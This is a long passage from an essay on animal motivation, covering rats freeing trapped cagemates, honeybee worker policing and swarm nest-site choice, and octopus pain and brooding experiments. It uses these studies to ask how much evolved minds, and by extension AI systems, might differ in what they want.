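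In a more disturbing experiment, published in 2020, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge used a rod that gave rats an electric shock. Whenever a rat came close to the rod, a laser activated cells in part of the rat's amygdala. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these went back and touched it repeatedly. A shock rod is further from ordinary human aims than anything a wild rat pursues, yet the brain mechanism that made the rats want it is probably much like our own. The experiment shows that sharing a mechanism with humans puts surprisingly weak limits on what an animal can come to want, though it does not show that such motives arise naturally, because the researchers created the attraction with a laser.

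### Rats that free their cagemates

Panksepp's CARE system explains why a mother looks after her pups. It is less clear whether a rat will make an effort to help another adult. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason of the University of Chicago reported an experiment on this question in *Science*.

The experimenters housed rats in pairs for two weeks. They then shut one rat of each pair in a narrow plastic tube in an arena where its cagemate could move freely. The tube's door opened only from the outside, and no one trained the free rat to open it. Each pair had a one-hour session a day for twelve days. If the free rat had not opened the door after 40 minutes, the experimenters opened it halfway so that the trapped rat could get out.

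Of 30 rats with a cagemate trapped in a tube, 23 learned to open the tube's door, typically after about a week. Only 5 of 40 control rats, whose tube was empty or held a toy rat, learned to do so. Some rats with a trapped cagemate also had a second tube containing five chocolate chips. These rats opened both tubes about equally quickly and on average left one or two chips for the cagemate, whereas rats on their own ate all five.

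The free rats may have opened the door because they wanted company. Bartal and her colleagues tested this by having the trapped rat escape into a separate arena, and the free rats kept opening the door. But they had already learned to do so when it led to contact, and a habit can last for a while without its reward. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues therefore started with the separate arena. Their rats showed little sign of learning to open the door when it brought no contact, and they opened it sooner once it did. Rats also live in burrows, so a tube may distress them less than it would distress us.

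Later experiments used water, which rats dislike more clearly. In 2015, Nobuya Sato and colleagues found that rats learned to open a door for a cagemate stuck in a pool, but did not open it when the cagemate was dry. A rat that only wanted company should have opened it in both cases. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned faster. Silberberg's group still thought social contact could explain such results. Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel then designed a task in which a rat pulled a chain to let its cagemate out of the water, with no chance of contact afterwards. The rats still learned to do it, so company is probably only part of the reason rats open doors.

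A rat may also want a trapped rat's distress to end because it is unpleasant to be near, rather than because it cares about the other rat. In 2016, Bartal and colleagues gave rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, and they became less likely to free a cagemate. They still opened a tube for chocolate, so they were not too drowsy or clumsy to open one. This suggests that rats help partly because they are upset themselves. Much human kindness may begin in the same way, but people can also help someone whose suffering they never see.

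### What a mind without the mammalian core would lack

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They take Panksepp's seven systems as the mammalian values. Much of what people call values, such as rules about food or property, would then result from intelligent mammals living together for a long time. Sarma and Hay suggest that an AI system could start with a mammalian core and refine it by observing people, which might require fewer examples than learning human values from scratch.

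Rats give a rough picture of the first component without the other two. They become attached to their companions and may respond to their distress, but their concern is narrow. In 2014, Bartal and colleagues found that rats would free strangers of their own strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar one. If they had lived with one rat of the other strain, they helped strangers of that strain too. Pups raised from birth with another strain later helped that strain and not their own. Rats seem to inherit a readiness to help, while experience determines which animals they help. This fits a division into a core and something learned, although each rat learns within its own lifetime, without anything like human culture.

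Sarma and Hay accept Bostrom's view that intelligence does not bring any particular goal with it, so they expect neither friendliness nor malice by default from a mind without the core. They do not predict in detail what such a mind would want, but say its goals might be "completely arbitrary from the perspective of human values". Their example of a badly specified goal is a household robot that correctly works out that the family's pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner, because it does not recognise how attached the family is to the animal. A better-informed robot would know about the attachment, but if the core supplies the caring, as their division implies, that knowledge would not make the robot attached to anything.

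Beren Millidge, who draws on both neuroscience and machine learning, gives the core a much smaller role. He suggests that most human values are concepts people learn from language and culture, which connect only loosely to hunger and other innate drives. An AI trained on human writing should therefore form similar concepts without being a mammal. He calls this account speculative and considers getting an AI to act on those concepts a separate problem, and the most uncertain one. The rats in the tube experiment have no language, so at least one ingredient of kindness does not depend on it. The experiment does not show whether language would be enough to produce kindness by another route.

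### How old the accident of kindness is

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think chance played a large part in how humans became kind. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online supplement, they guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another to tell friends from enemies. Their brains were much alike, so each could use its own as a template for the others. On this account, imitating others' feelings led the imitator to feel them too, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Friendship, family love and romantic love later blended into a more general goodwill.

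A machine that learns to predict people does not begin with a human-like brain, so it can't use this shortcut in the same way. It can learn that a stubbed toe hurts without being able to feel pain. Even some evolved aliens might lack kindness. They might cooperate based on exactly how closely they were related to each individual, or through explicit agreements.

Yudkowsky and Soares focus their account on hominids and other primates, but they allow that its roots may be much older, and experiments on rats suggest that they are. In 2019, Maria Carrillo and colleagues reported that some cells in a rat's anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to pain, became active both when the rat received a shock and when it saw another rat receive one. With that region switched off, rats froze less when they saw another in distress. This is close to the leak that Yudkowsky and Soares describe,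 in an animal that did not evolve under hominid politics. In Bartal's fostering experiment, rats helped the strain they had grown up with and ignored their own, so they were not calculating relatedness.

If rats and humans inherited this response from a common ancestor, the accident that produced it happened before their lineages split, at least 75 million years ago. It may have come from parental care, as the primatologist Frans de Waal argued, because a mother who is disturbed by her infant's cries will attend to it sooner. If the response evolved separately in rodents and primates, it is younger but less accidental, since it evolved twice. Either way, primate politics seems more likely to have extended an old response than to have created it.

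However, the evidence covers only the response to distress. Human kindness can also include fairness, concern for people one will never meet and the belief that a stranger's pain matters as much as a friend's. Yudkowsky and Soares trace part of that universal concern to religion, and nothing in the rat studies suggests that this concern is older than culture.

Helping can also come from different mechanisms. Elise Nowbahari and colleagues tied ants under sand with nylon thread, and their nestmates dug them out and bit at the thread. Marco Vasconcelos and others used this result to argue that rescue alone is not enough to show empathy in ants or rats. An ant may help without any sense of how the trapped ant feels. Rescue behavior can therefore evolve more than once, but the motives behind it need not be the same. Comparing more mammals will not show how often sympathy evolves, because any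 sympathy they share may come from a single common ancestor.

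## Honeybees and their colonies

Insects and mammals have evolved separately for more than 500 million years, so we could learn more from honeybees than from rats about how far motivations can differ. Honeybees also live in a way that very few mammals do. A colony has one queen, who lays nearly all the eggs, and tens of thousands of workers, her daughters, who do almost everything else. In summer it also has males, called drones, who do little except try to mate with queens from other colonies.

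### A duty to kill one's brothers

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), used bees to argue that a moral sense could lead to conduct very different from ours. He compared the moral sense to the sense of beauty, which various animals seem to have, though they admire different things. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Both examples come from real bee behavior. Workers drive the drones out of the hive when food runs short, usually in autumn, and the drones starve. Queens sting rival queens to death.

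The philosopher Sharon Street built an argument about ethics on examples like Darwin's. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asks what we would value if we had evolved more like other animals. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that the situation called for killing another male's young, and the mother would soon accept the killer as a mate. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might care overwhelmingly about the community and see our own survival as good only when it was useful to others. Street thinks people inherit a tendency to feel that certain things call for certain responses, rather than moral judgments themselves, and that language and reflection then work on that tendency. She argues that if we had inherited different tendencies, our considered judgments would have been different too.

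Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes they would hold after reflection. A realist has to explain how natural selection relates to these truths. If there is no relation, it would be an enormous coincidence if our values were mostly correct, as if a boat drifting on the wind and tides had happened to reach Bermuda. Reflection could not correct our values, because we can only test some of them against others, and selection has influenced them all. The realist could answer that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, but Street thinks a better explanation is that parents who felt they ought to look after their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct.

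In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Knut Olav Skarsaune defends the realist by arguing that evolution poses no new problem for realism, whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If this claim is true, selection led our ancestors to enjoy certain things and to judge them good, and those judgments were often correct because the pleasure made the things good. If the claim is false, a great many of our judgments are mistaken, and the sceptical conclusion that Street considers far-fetched is right.

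Street could object that selection also explains why we find the claim about pleasure so convincing. Skarsaune's reply shows that the realist doesn't have to assume a coincidence if the claim is true, but it gives no independent reason to believe the claim. The dispute matters less than it seems for the range of possible motivations, because both sides can accept that bee-like people would have very different values. They disagree about whether those people would be making a mistake.

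### Why workers destroy each other's eggs

Darwin's bee-like women are another invented example, but real worker bees kill relatives in a way he did not mention, by eating the eggs their sisters lay. Biologists predicted this from bees' unusual genetics before anyone had shown it in honeybees.

Female bees develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have one. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, so a worker can have sons. Her relatedness to another bee is the probability that a gene picked at random from her is also in that bee because of their shared ancestry. For her own son it is 1/2. For the queen's son, her brother, it is 1/4, because there is a 1/2 chance that she got the gene from the queen and, if she did, a 1/2 chance that the queen also passed it to him.

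Another worker's son is her nephew, and her relatedness to him depends on how many males the queen mated with. A drone has a single set of chromosomes, so all his sperm are identical and two of his daughters share everything they got from him. Sisters with the same father therefore have a relatedness of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, while sisters with different fathers have a relatedness of 1/4. If the queen mated with *n* unrelated males who each fathered the same number of workers, a worker's average relatedness to her sisters is

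(1/*n*)(3/4) + (1 − 1/*n*)(1/4) = 1/4 + 1/(2*n*).

A sister passes half of her genes to her son, so a worker's average relatedness to a nephew is half of this:

1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

A worker's relatedness to her brothers is 1/4. Her relatedness to her nephews is 3/8 if the queen mated with one male, 1/4 if she mated with two, and 1/8 + 1/40 = 0.15 if she mated with ten. In a colony whose queen mated with ten males, if a worker destroys a nephew's egg and a brother is reared instead, her relatedness to the reared male rises from 0.15 to 0.25. She would still do best by laying her own egg, because her relatedness to a son is 0.5 however often the queen mated. Each worker therefore has something to gain both from breeding and from stopping other workers from breeding.

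Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, which is why Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher chose honeybees for a test of this theory in 1989. Ratnieks describes the experiment in *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides. The two researchers collected queen-laid eggs from colonies that had a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies that had lost theirs. They used forceps to move both kinds into neighbouring drone cells, then put the comb in another colony, behind a grid that kept its queen away. After an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone, while queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies discriminated against worker-laid eggs. In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) cites the experiment as showing that fewer than 1 in 100 worker-laid eggs survive to develop.

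The bees also made many mistakes. According to *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014), workers in early experiments killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen's. This was probably partly because researchers had handled the eggs with forceps or moved them to an unfamiliar colony. When researchers left the queen's eggs where she had laid them, workers removed only 9.6% of those in drone cells over two days, and the queen soon replaced most of the lost eggs.

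To estimate how often workers try to breed in an ordinary colony, Visscher identified the mothers of nearly 2,000 eggs using an enzyme that differed between queens and most of their workers. After correcting for eggs that other bees had already removed, he estimated that workers laid about 7% of the male eggs, although only about one worker in 10,000 was laying. Yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. At the rate Visscher measured, other bees would remove half of the worker-laid eggs within about 27 minutes.

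Relatedness may not fully explain why workers police each other, since a colony also gets less work done when its workers breed. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004) says that biologists had largely ignored this cost. Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers later compared 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. Among the species with data on policing, workers policed each other in all seven where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and in seven of the 34 where they were not. So relatedness seems to matter a good deal, and efficiency may explain the policing in at least some of the last seven species.

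Policing also complicates Street's picture of insects devoted to their community. Ratnieks and Wenseleers compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, and found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. A worker who never lays may be altruistic partly because her sisters would eat the egg. The University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution* calls worker insects "to some degree oppressed", although they still benefit genetically from the siblings they raise.

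This arithmetic explains why policing spread, but bees don't do the calculation. A worker may be responding to something much simpler, perhaps a scent that the queen leaves on her eggs. Once a worker's egg hatches, other workers treat the larva just like one of the queen's. They may be unable to tell the larvae apart, but this suggests that any motivation here is directed at eggs that smell wrong, not at having more brothers and fewer nephews in the colony.

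A colony that has lost its queen and failed to raise another offers something like a devaluation test, because the workers have no more brothers to favour. Workers normally stop policing then, and many lay eggs, so the colony rears a last batch of males before it dies out. *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony* (Châline, Martin and Ratnieks) reports an exception, a colony where 12.6% of the workers had active ovaries and laid many eggs, yet policing continued. The bees kept policing even though it was destroying the colony's last chance of having descendants, much as a rat may keep pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants.

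### What moves a single bee

A forager's search for nectar is a stronger candidate for a motivation. Most of what she gathers is for the colony, and the young she helps feed are her sisters and brothers. She learns about the colony's needs partly by exchanging food with other workers. *In search of behavioral and brain processes involved in honey bee dance communication* suggests that in a hungry colony these exchanges make a bee more inclined to forage and, afterwards, to dance.

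In *Food wanting is mediated by transient activation of dopaminergic signaling*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked whether dopamine produces something like the "wanting" that Berridge and Robinson distinguished from liking in rats. They measured dopamine in the brains of bees at different stages of a foraging trip. Carvalho da Silva, Bestea and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *When the society dictates food search*, a review that shares two authors with the study. Dopamine was high in bees leaving the hive or arriving at a familiar feeder. It was lower once they had fed and flown home, and it rose again in bees performing the waggle dance, which tells other workers where to find food. A drug that blocks dopamine reduced foraging. Hunger also raised dopamine, and extra dopamine made partly fed bees respond more to sugar.

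Another experiment exposed foragers to predatory hornets at a feeder. The survivors visited it less and gave stop signals to bees that were still dancing for it. Dopamine was low both in the survivors and in the dancers that received the signals, even though hornets had not attacked those dancers. The signals apparently reduced the dancers' motivation to visit the feeder.

Barron, Fahrbach and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Food wanting is mediated by transient activation of dopaminergic signaling"*, raised concerns about the measurements and their interpretation, and thought biologists should not broadly accept the claim until those concerns were addressed. Su and Giurfa (2023), in *Response to comment on Food Wanting is Mediated by Transient Activation*, defended the measurements and answered the alternative explanations. The measurements alone could reflect arousal or movement, since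 a bee about to fly or dance differs in many ways from one that has just fed. The drug experiments help, but dopamine affects activity as well as appetite, so they don't fully rule out these explanations.

Biologists first linked dopamine in bees to punishment, because bees with blocked dopamine receptors learn poorly that a smell predicts an electric shock. A related chemical, octopamine, seemed to signal reward. When experimenters presented a smell and then activated a single octopamine neuron, bees learned the smell as if they had received sugar. When foragers had to choose between a familiar feeder and one that other bees were advertising with dances, octopamine sent them back to the familiar feeder, while dopamine made them pay more attention to the dances. Carvalho da Silva and colleagues suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons handle wanting and punishment. If so, bees and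 rats would have a similar mechanism for wanting, but the systems around it would differ somewhat.

The mechanism can lead a bee towards something harmful, as it did with the rats and the shock rod. *Blocking Honeybee Preference for Neonicotinoids by Interfering With Dopamine Signaling* (2026) reports that honeybees come to prefer food containing thiamethoxam, a toxic insecticide. The researchers suspected that dopamine was involved, although ten days on the insecticide did not change dopamine levels in the brains of resting bees.

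In 2022, Matilda Gibbons, Lars Chittka and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders marked with different colours. Some feeders held a strong sugar solution but were heated to 55°C, while the others were cool. When the cool feeders were just as sweet, bees tended to avoid the hot ones. As the researchers made the cool feeders less sweet, bees fed from the hot ones more often. The bees relied on colours they had learned, so they were weighing remembered sweetness against remembered heat, not just showing a reflex in the feet that sugar weakened.

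The result does not establish that insects feel pain, though many people took it as evidence that they do. A nematode worm with 302 neurons makes a similar trade-off, crossing a harmful barrier more readily when it is hungry and smells food. In 2017, Julia Groening and colleagues offered injured honeybees a choice between plain sugar solution and sugar solution with morphine, and the bees did not shift towards the morphine. This is some evidence against pain, though morphine may not relieve pain in bees. The trade-off is good evidence of motivation whether or not bees feel pain, because it shows that they can weigh two quite different things against each other.

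Chittka's laboratory also studied whether bumblebees play. Hiruni Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2022) gave 45 bees a clear path to food, with small wooden balls on either side. The bees left the path to roll balls, between once and 117 times each, and got no food for it. In a second experiment, other bees spent time in two chambers of different colours, only one of which contained balls. When the researchers then offered both chambers without balls, the bees preferred the colour of the chamber that had contained them. Young bees rolled balls more than old ones, as one would expect of play.

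A ball may set off movements that bees use for handling flowers or clearing rubbish from the nest, and those movements might be rewarding in themselves because they are usually useful. This explanation is hard to distinguish from play because it would also account for the bees' preference for the coloured chamber. Much of what kittens do with a ball of wool probably has the same origin. Both explanations involve motivation, since the bees seem to have wanted to roll balls when it brought them no food.

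### How a swarm chooses a home

When a colony outgrows its nest, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, and they hang in a cluster from a branch. A few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree or another cavity. Thomas Seeley, a biologist at Cornell University, has spent decades working out how they decide. A scout that finds a good site returns and performs a waggle dance, which shows other bees the site's direction and distance. The better the site, the more times she repeats the dance. She then goes back to inspect it, dances less after each trip and eventually stops, even if the site is excellent. A site keeps its support only if new scouts start dancing for it fast enough to replace those that stop.

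Honeybee swarms choose nest sites surprisingly well. On an island with few natural nest sites, Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered five swarms a choice of five boxes. One box held 40 litres, a volume bees like, and the other four were mediocre because they were too small. Four of the five swarms chose the large box.

Scouts might remain divided between two equally good sites. In 2012, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues gave swarms two identical boxes and marked the scouts that visited each one with a different colour of paint. Scouts dancing for one box received stop signals (a head-butt with a short buzz) mainly from scouts marked at the other. A dancer stops dancing after receiving enough of these signals.

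A simple version of the researchers' mathematical model shows why this helps. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts committed to the two sites, and let *u* be the share that is uncommitted. Scouts discover a site at rate *γ*, recruit others to it at rate *ρ*, lose interest at rate *λ* and stop their rivals at rate *σ*. Support for the first site then changes at the rate

*γu* + *ρua* − *λa* − *σab*,

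and support for the second follows the same formula with *a* and *b* exchanged. Subtracting one from the other shows that a small lead, *a* − *b*, grows if *ρu* − *λ* is positive and shrinks if it is negative. In a steady tie, where both sites have support *x*, the formula must equal zero, which gives

*ρu* − *λ* = *σx* − *γu*/*x*.

Without stop signals, *σ* is zero and the right-hand side is negative, so any small lead disappears and the swarm stays divided. If the signals are strong enough, the right-hand side becomes positive and a lead of a few bees grows into a majority. At first the signals affect dancers for both sites equally, but they leave more scouts uncommitted, and the slightly larger group of dancers can recruit more of them.

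The scouts don't have to wait for everyone to agree. In 2004, Seeley and Visscher tested whether scouts respond to the number of bees at a site. They put five good boxes close together, so that scouts who would have met at one entrance spread out over five. The dancing continued as usual, but the swarm took much longer to prepare for flight. The threshold, or quorum, seems to be roughly 20 to 30 scouts at the site at once. Scouts that notice a quorum return to the cluster and make a high-pitched piping sound, and the other bees warm up their flight muscles. The swarm then takes off, although most of its members have never seen the new home.

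Most scouts visit only one site, so hardly any bee can tell which of several is best. Yet the swarm reliably picks the larger box. It has a ranking that no scout has, and a researcher can predict its choice better from the quality of the sites than by following any one bee. Because scouts inspect sites repeatedly, the swarm should also be able to drop a site if it floods before the swarm departs. This looks like a preference of the colony, if the test of a preference is reaching the same result by several routes.

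It is less clear that a colony wants a kind of thing that no individual bee wants. The swarm and each of its scouts are looking for the same thing, a dry cavity of the right size. A better candidate is the temperature of the brood nest, which a colony keeps at about 35°C. Workers shiver to warm the nest and fan their wings or spread water to cool it, and they start doing so at slightly different temperatures. The colony can hold a steady 35°C without any bee aiming for it. But if each worker simply reacts to being too hot or too cold, the colony works like a large, flexible thermostat, and saying that it has a goal adds little to a description of what the workers do. The same difficulty arises with companies, although their members can also talk about the group's aims.

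### Whether bees are a separate case

Honeybee motivations do not come from human data, and humans have shaped them only slightly, by breeding bees for gentleness and honey. It is harder to judge whether they evolved independently of ours. The last ancestor that bees shared with us was probably a small, simple animal, and it probably used dopamine, since dopamine is widespread among animals. If dopamine already drove that ancestor's search for food, bees and rats inherited the same mechanism and are not two fully independent examples. If each lineage began using dopamine this way separately, evolution may produce mechanisms for wanting fairly easily. Experiments on only two kinds of animal cannot show which happened, but a survey of many distantly related animals might.

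The common ancestor of bees and humans certainly had no queen, no hive and no drones to throw out in autumn. Bees acquired these much later, so their aims diverged from ours even if they inherited the whole mechanism of motivation. Some of their aims are very strange by human standards. Probably the strangest is destroying eggs that would become their nephews, but the evidence for a motivation is also weakest there, since a simple response to the smell of an egg would explain most of the behavior. The evidence is much better for a bumblebee that puts up with a hot feeder to get sweeter food, an aim any human can understand.

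## Octopuses

Writers who want a real example of an alien mind often choose the octopus. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith writes in *The Mind of an Octopus*, an essay drawn from his 2016 book *Other Minds*, that octopuses and their relatives are "probably the closest we will come to meeting an intelligent alien". His reason is that large brains evolved separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods, the group that contains octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Octopuses are molluscs, like snails and clams, and their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived some 600 million years ago. It was probably a flattened, worm-like animal with a simple nervous system and hardly any brain.

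Octopuses are useful for the comparison because their large brains evolved separately from ours. They are as distantly related to us as honeybees are. Insects and molluscs belong to the same major branch of the animal kingdom, so we share the same last common ancestor with both, a worm-like creature. But a honeybee has about a million neurons, while a common octopus has about 500 million, close to the range of dogs.

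Godfrey-Smith treats octopuses as an entirely separate evolutionary experiment in complex minds. This is more convincing for brains than for motivations. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably a worm-like animal that had to find food and avoid harm, and both lineages could have inherited whatever made it do so. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* that biologists can trace at least 30 systems of neuropeptides, small molecules that nerve cells use as signals, back to that ancestor. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether learning from reward and punishment evolved several times, or began in the common ancestor and became more elaborate in each lineage.

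### Eight arms and one animal

An octopus has nearly twice as many neurons in its arms as in its central brain. Each sucker may have 10,000 neurons for touch and taste, and a surgically removed arm can still reach and grasp. This raises the question of whether an octopus wants anything as a whole animal, or whether its eight arms each react to what they touch.

In 2011, Tamar Gutnick, Ruth Byrne and colleagues tested this with a transparent maze. To reach food, an octopus had to send one arm along a path that left the water, where the arm's chemical sensors could not guide it. But the octopus could see the food, and after much practice nearly all the animals learned to steer an arm to it. The arm still felt its way along, so the brain apparently chose the destination and the arm worked out some of the details. A honeybee swarm, by contrast, chooses its nest site without such central control.

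Captive octopuses also respond to particular people. At the Seattle Aquarium, Roland Anderson and his colleagues had one keeper feed eight giant Pacific octopuses while another touched them with a bristly stick. After two weeks, all eight behaved differently towards the two keepers, who wore identical uniforms. Other octopuses have blown pill bottles around their tanks with jets of water, apparently as play. One at the University of Otago in New Zealand kept short-circuiting the lights by squirting water at the bulbs, until the staff released it because of the cost. Nobody knows why it did this, but the bright light may have bothered it. If so, its desire for darkness was an ordinary one, even though its nervous system is very different from ours.

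### One clutch of eggs

Most octopuses live alone and come together mainly to mate. *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* gives a usual lifespan of one or two years for species in shallow water and an estimated seven to ten for some in cold or deep water. Octopuses generally breed once and then die. A mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so her young never meet her and would have no use for the cries that Panksepp's PANIC/GRIEF system produces.

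In *Multiple optic gland signaling pathways implicated*, Wang and Ragsdale (2018) followed 16 brooding California two-spot octopuses in the laboratory. At first the mothers guarded their eggs, stroked them and blew water over them. They still ate more than one crab a day on average, but they grabbed crabs that passed the den instead of going out to hunt. After about eight days they stopped eating, although live prey was always available. Once a female had gone four days without food, nobody saw her eat again. About eleven days later the females began to decline. They left their eggs and either lay on the bottom of the tank or repeatedly threw themselves into its corners until they had wounds that did not heal. A few ate the tips of their own arms.

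A mother octopus that stops eating has more likely lost her hunger than resisted it for the sake of her eggs. In the earlier stage, she could guard them and eat at the same time, so refusing a crab at the door of the den has no obvious benefit for the eggs. She also keeps fasting after she has abandoned them. *Cephalopods as Predators* reports that males also lose their appetite as they age, and they have no eggs to look after. Starvation is not the cause of her decline, because common octopus females can fast for more than 38 days and stay alert.

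The change depends on the optic glands, two small organs between the eyes and the brain that resemble the pituitary gland in vertebrates. In 1977, the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed them from brooding Caribbean two-spot octopuses that had stopped eating. The mothers abandoned their eggs, started eating again and gained weight, and some mated again. They lived 5.75 months longer than octopuses that kept their glands, a long time for such a short-lived animal.

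Wodinsky called the glands a self-destruct system, and biologists spent decades looking for the hormone responsible. Wang and Ragsdale found signs of several. They compared gene activity in the glands of females at each stage. After mating, activity fell in genes for neuropeptides that affect feeding in other animals and rose in genes for making steroids. A gene linked to insulin signalling became more active when the females stopped eating. These changes coincide with the behaviour, but the comparison can't show which of them cause it. The researchers also had only two samples from females in decline.

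Nobody knows why the mothers die, but Z. Yan Wang told Live Science that the most likely reason is cannibalism, since surviving older octopuses might eat each other's young. If she is right, natural selection has made mothers lose interest in food because their survival would endanger the next generation. Selection has produced something similar in Pacific salmon, which are more closely related to us and also die after breeding once.

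Removing the glands makes an octopus stop guarding its eggs and start feeding and sometimes mating. It keeps enough skill to feed itself, so this is a real case of motivations changing while abilities remain. It differs somewhat from replacing the goal in an imaginary machine, because the glands also affect the octopus's metabolism and both sets of aims were already part of its life.

### A test for pain

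In 2021, Robyn Crook of San Francisco State University published an experiment testing whether octopuses avoid places where they have been in pain. Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* describes her method as a common way of studying pain in rats and mice. Crook used 29 pygmy octopuses with bodies about 14 millimetres long, not counting the head and arms. On the first day, she let each octopus explore a small tank with spots on the walls at one end and stripes at the other, and recorded which end it preferred.

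The next day, she injected each octopus with a little saline in one arm and shut it in the end it liked less for 20 minutes. She then injected eight of them with dilute acetic acid in a neighbouring arm and the other seven with saline again, and shut each octopus in the end it had preferred. Five or six hours later, she let them all choose freely. The eight given acid now avoided the end they used to like, while the other seven had not changed their preference.

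The octopuses' final choice depended on memory rather than reflex. Crook had given the injections outside the test tank, and the octopuses received no acid during the choice, so they had to remember which walls they had seen while the acid was affecting their arm. The acid-injected octopuses had also rubbed the injection site with their beaks for the whole 20 minutes and removed a small patch of skin.

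A second experiment tested whether octopuses value relief. Some received acid and others saline before spending time in their preferred end. All then received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, at the same spot before going into the other end. The octopuses that had received acid later preferred the end where they had been under lidocaine, but those that had received saline did not, so lidocaine was evidently not attractive by itself.

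Sinmez and colleagues repeat an objection by Alexandra Schnell and others, who noticed that Crook had no group that received acid and then saline instead of lidocaine. Such a group was necessary because the octopuses had already spent 20 minutes at one end with acid in an arm. They might have moved to the lidocaine end to avoid the other end, as the octopuses in the first experiment did, and not because they valued the relief. The pain may also have partly worn off before the octopuses received lidocaine, more than an hour after the acid. In Crook's recordings, the nerves from an injected arm stayed active for more than half an hour.

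Octopus arms do so much processing that information about the injury might never have reached the brain, but Crook recorded the activity in the nerves that connect the arms to the brain.

The avoidance result is therefore good evidence of a motivation, although it comes from only fifteen animals of one species. The evidence for relief is weaker, and neither result shows that an octopus feels pain as we do. Terry Walters, who studies pain, told Scientific American that the closest researchers can get in other species is finding out what the animals try to avoid. British law has recognised cephalopods as sentient since 2022, after a review of more than 300 studies, though *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* says the evidence is incomplete and researchers still disagree about it.

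### Octopuses on ecstasy

MDMA (ecstasy) makes people friendlier, largely by raising serotonin levels between nerve cells. Edsinger and Dölen (2018), in *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*, tested whether it has the same effect on octopuses, which are mostly solitary. They put each octopus in the middle chamber of a three-chamber tank. One side chamber held another octopus in a plastic container with holes, and the other held an object, such as a Star Wars figure.

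Edsinger and Dölen tested four octopuses before and after a dose of MDMA. After the drug, the octopuses spent more time in the chamber with the other octopus, a male. They also touched his container with the undersides of their arms and bodies, which the researchers took as a sign of friendliness. The researchers also found that the part of the serotonin transporter to which MDMA attaches is much the same in octopuses and humans. The transporter is a protein that removes serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells.

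In a commentary, Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) found serious problems with the behavioural test. No octopus received a placebo, so the change could have come from repeated testing. Three of the four had already met the same male in an earlier experiment without drugs. By the last trial they might have learned that an octopus in a plastic container was no threat, which would make a cannibalistic animal bolder with or without MDMA. The figures for those three were also identical in two supposedly separate trials. When asked, the researchers confirmed that they had reused the earlier experiment's second trial as the "before" measurement in the drug test, which the paper had not mentioned.

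The touching is ambiguous as well, because octopuses explore all sorts of objects with the undersides of their arms. The experiment used four animals and no placebo, so it gives very little reason to think MDMA makes octopuses sociable. The finding about the transporter still makes it plausible that the drug acts on octopus serotonin, but it doesn't show what more serotonin does to an octopus.

### Old molecules and new uses

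The Marine Biological Laboratory, where Edsinger worked, announced that serotonin had regulated social behaviour for at least 500 million years. If that is right, octopuses and humans share part of the mechanism behind wanting company, and the octopus is a less independent example of non-human motivation than it seems. Alternatively, both lineages may have inherited serotonin but evolved different uses for it.

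Other animals give more support to the alternative. *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior* reports that injecting serotonin made slightly smaller crayfish more willing to fight a dominant rival again, but made the larger crayfish less willing. This behaviour is social but not friendly. *Extrasynaptic exocytosis and its mechanisms* reports that serotonin affects feeding in leeches and nematode worms. Octopuses have serotonin in their saliva. *Chemical Tools of Octopus maya during Crab Predation* reports that an octopus injected with a component of octopus saliva relaxed, turned pale and became less aggressive. The same component relaxes crabs, which octopuses eat.

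Serotonin may well have one general function in all these animals, perhaps adjusting how an animal responds to its circumstances, but a function that general does not determine whether the animal approaches a neighbour, fights it or ignores it. Lidocaine's effect on an injured octopus is also weak evidence about whether octopus pain and human pain have a common origin, because the drug works by blocking channels in nerve cells, and such channels are older than animals.

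Pain may still be a better candidate for a shared mechanism than sociability. The worm-like ancestor could have been injured and would have benefited from avoiding whatever injured it, but there is no particular reason to think it sought company. Evidence from octopuses and mammals alone can't settle whether the mechanism is shared, just as the dopamine experiments on bees and rats couldn't settle the origin of wanting.

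### Neighbours and hunting partners

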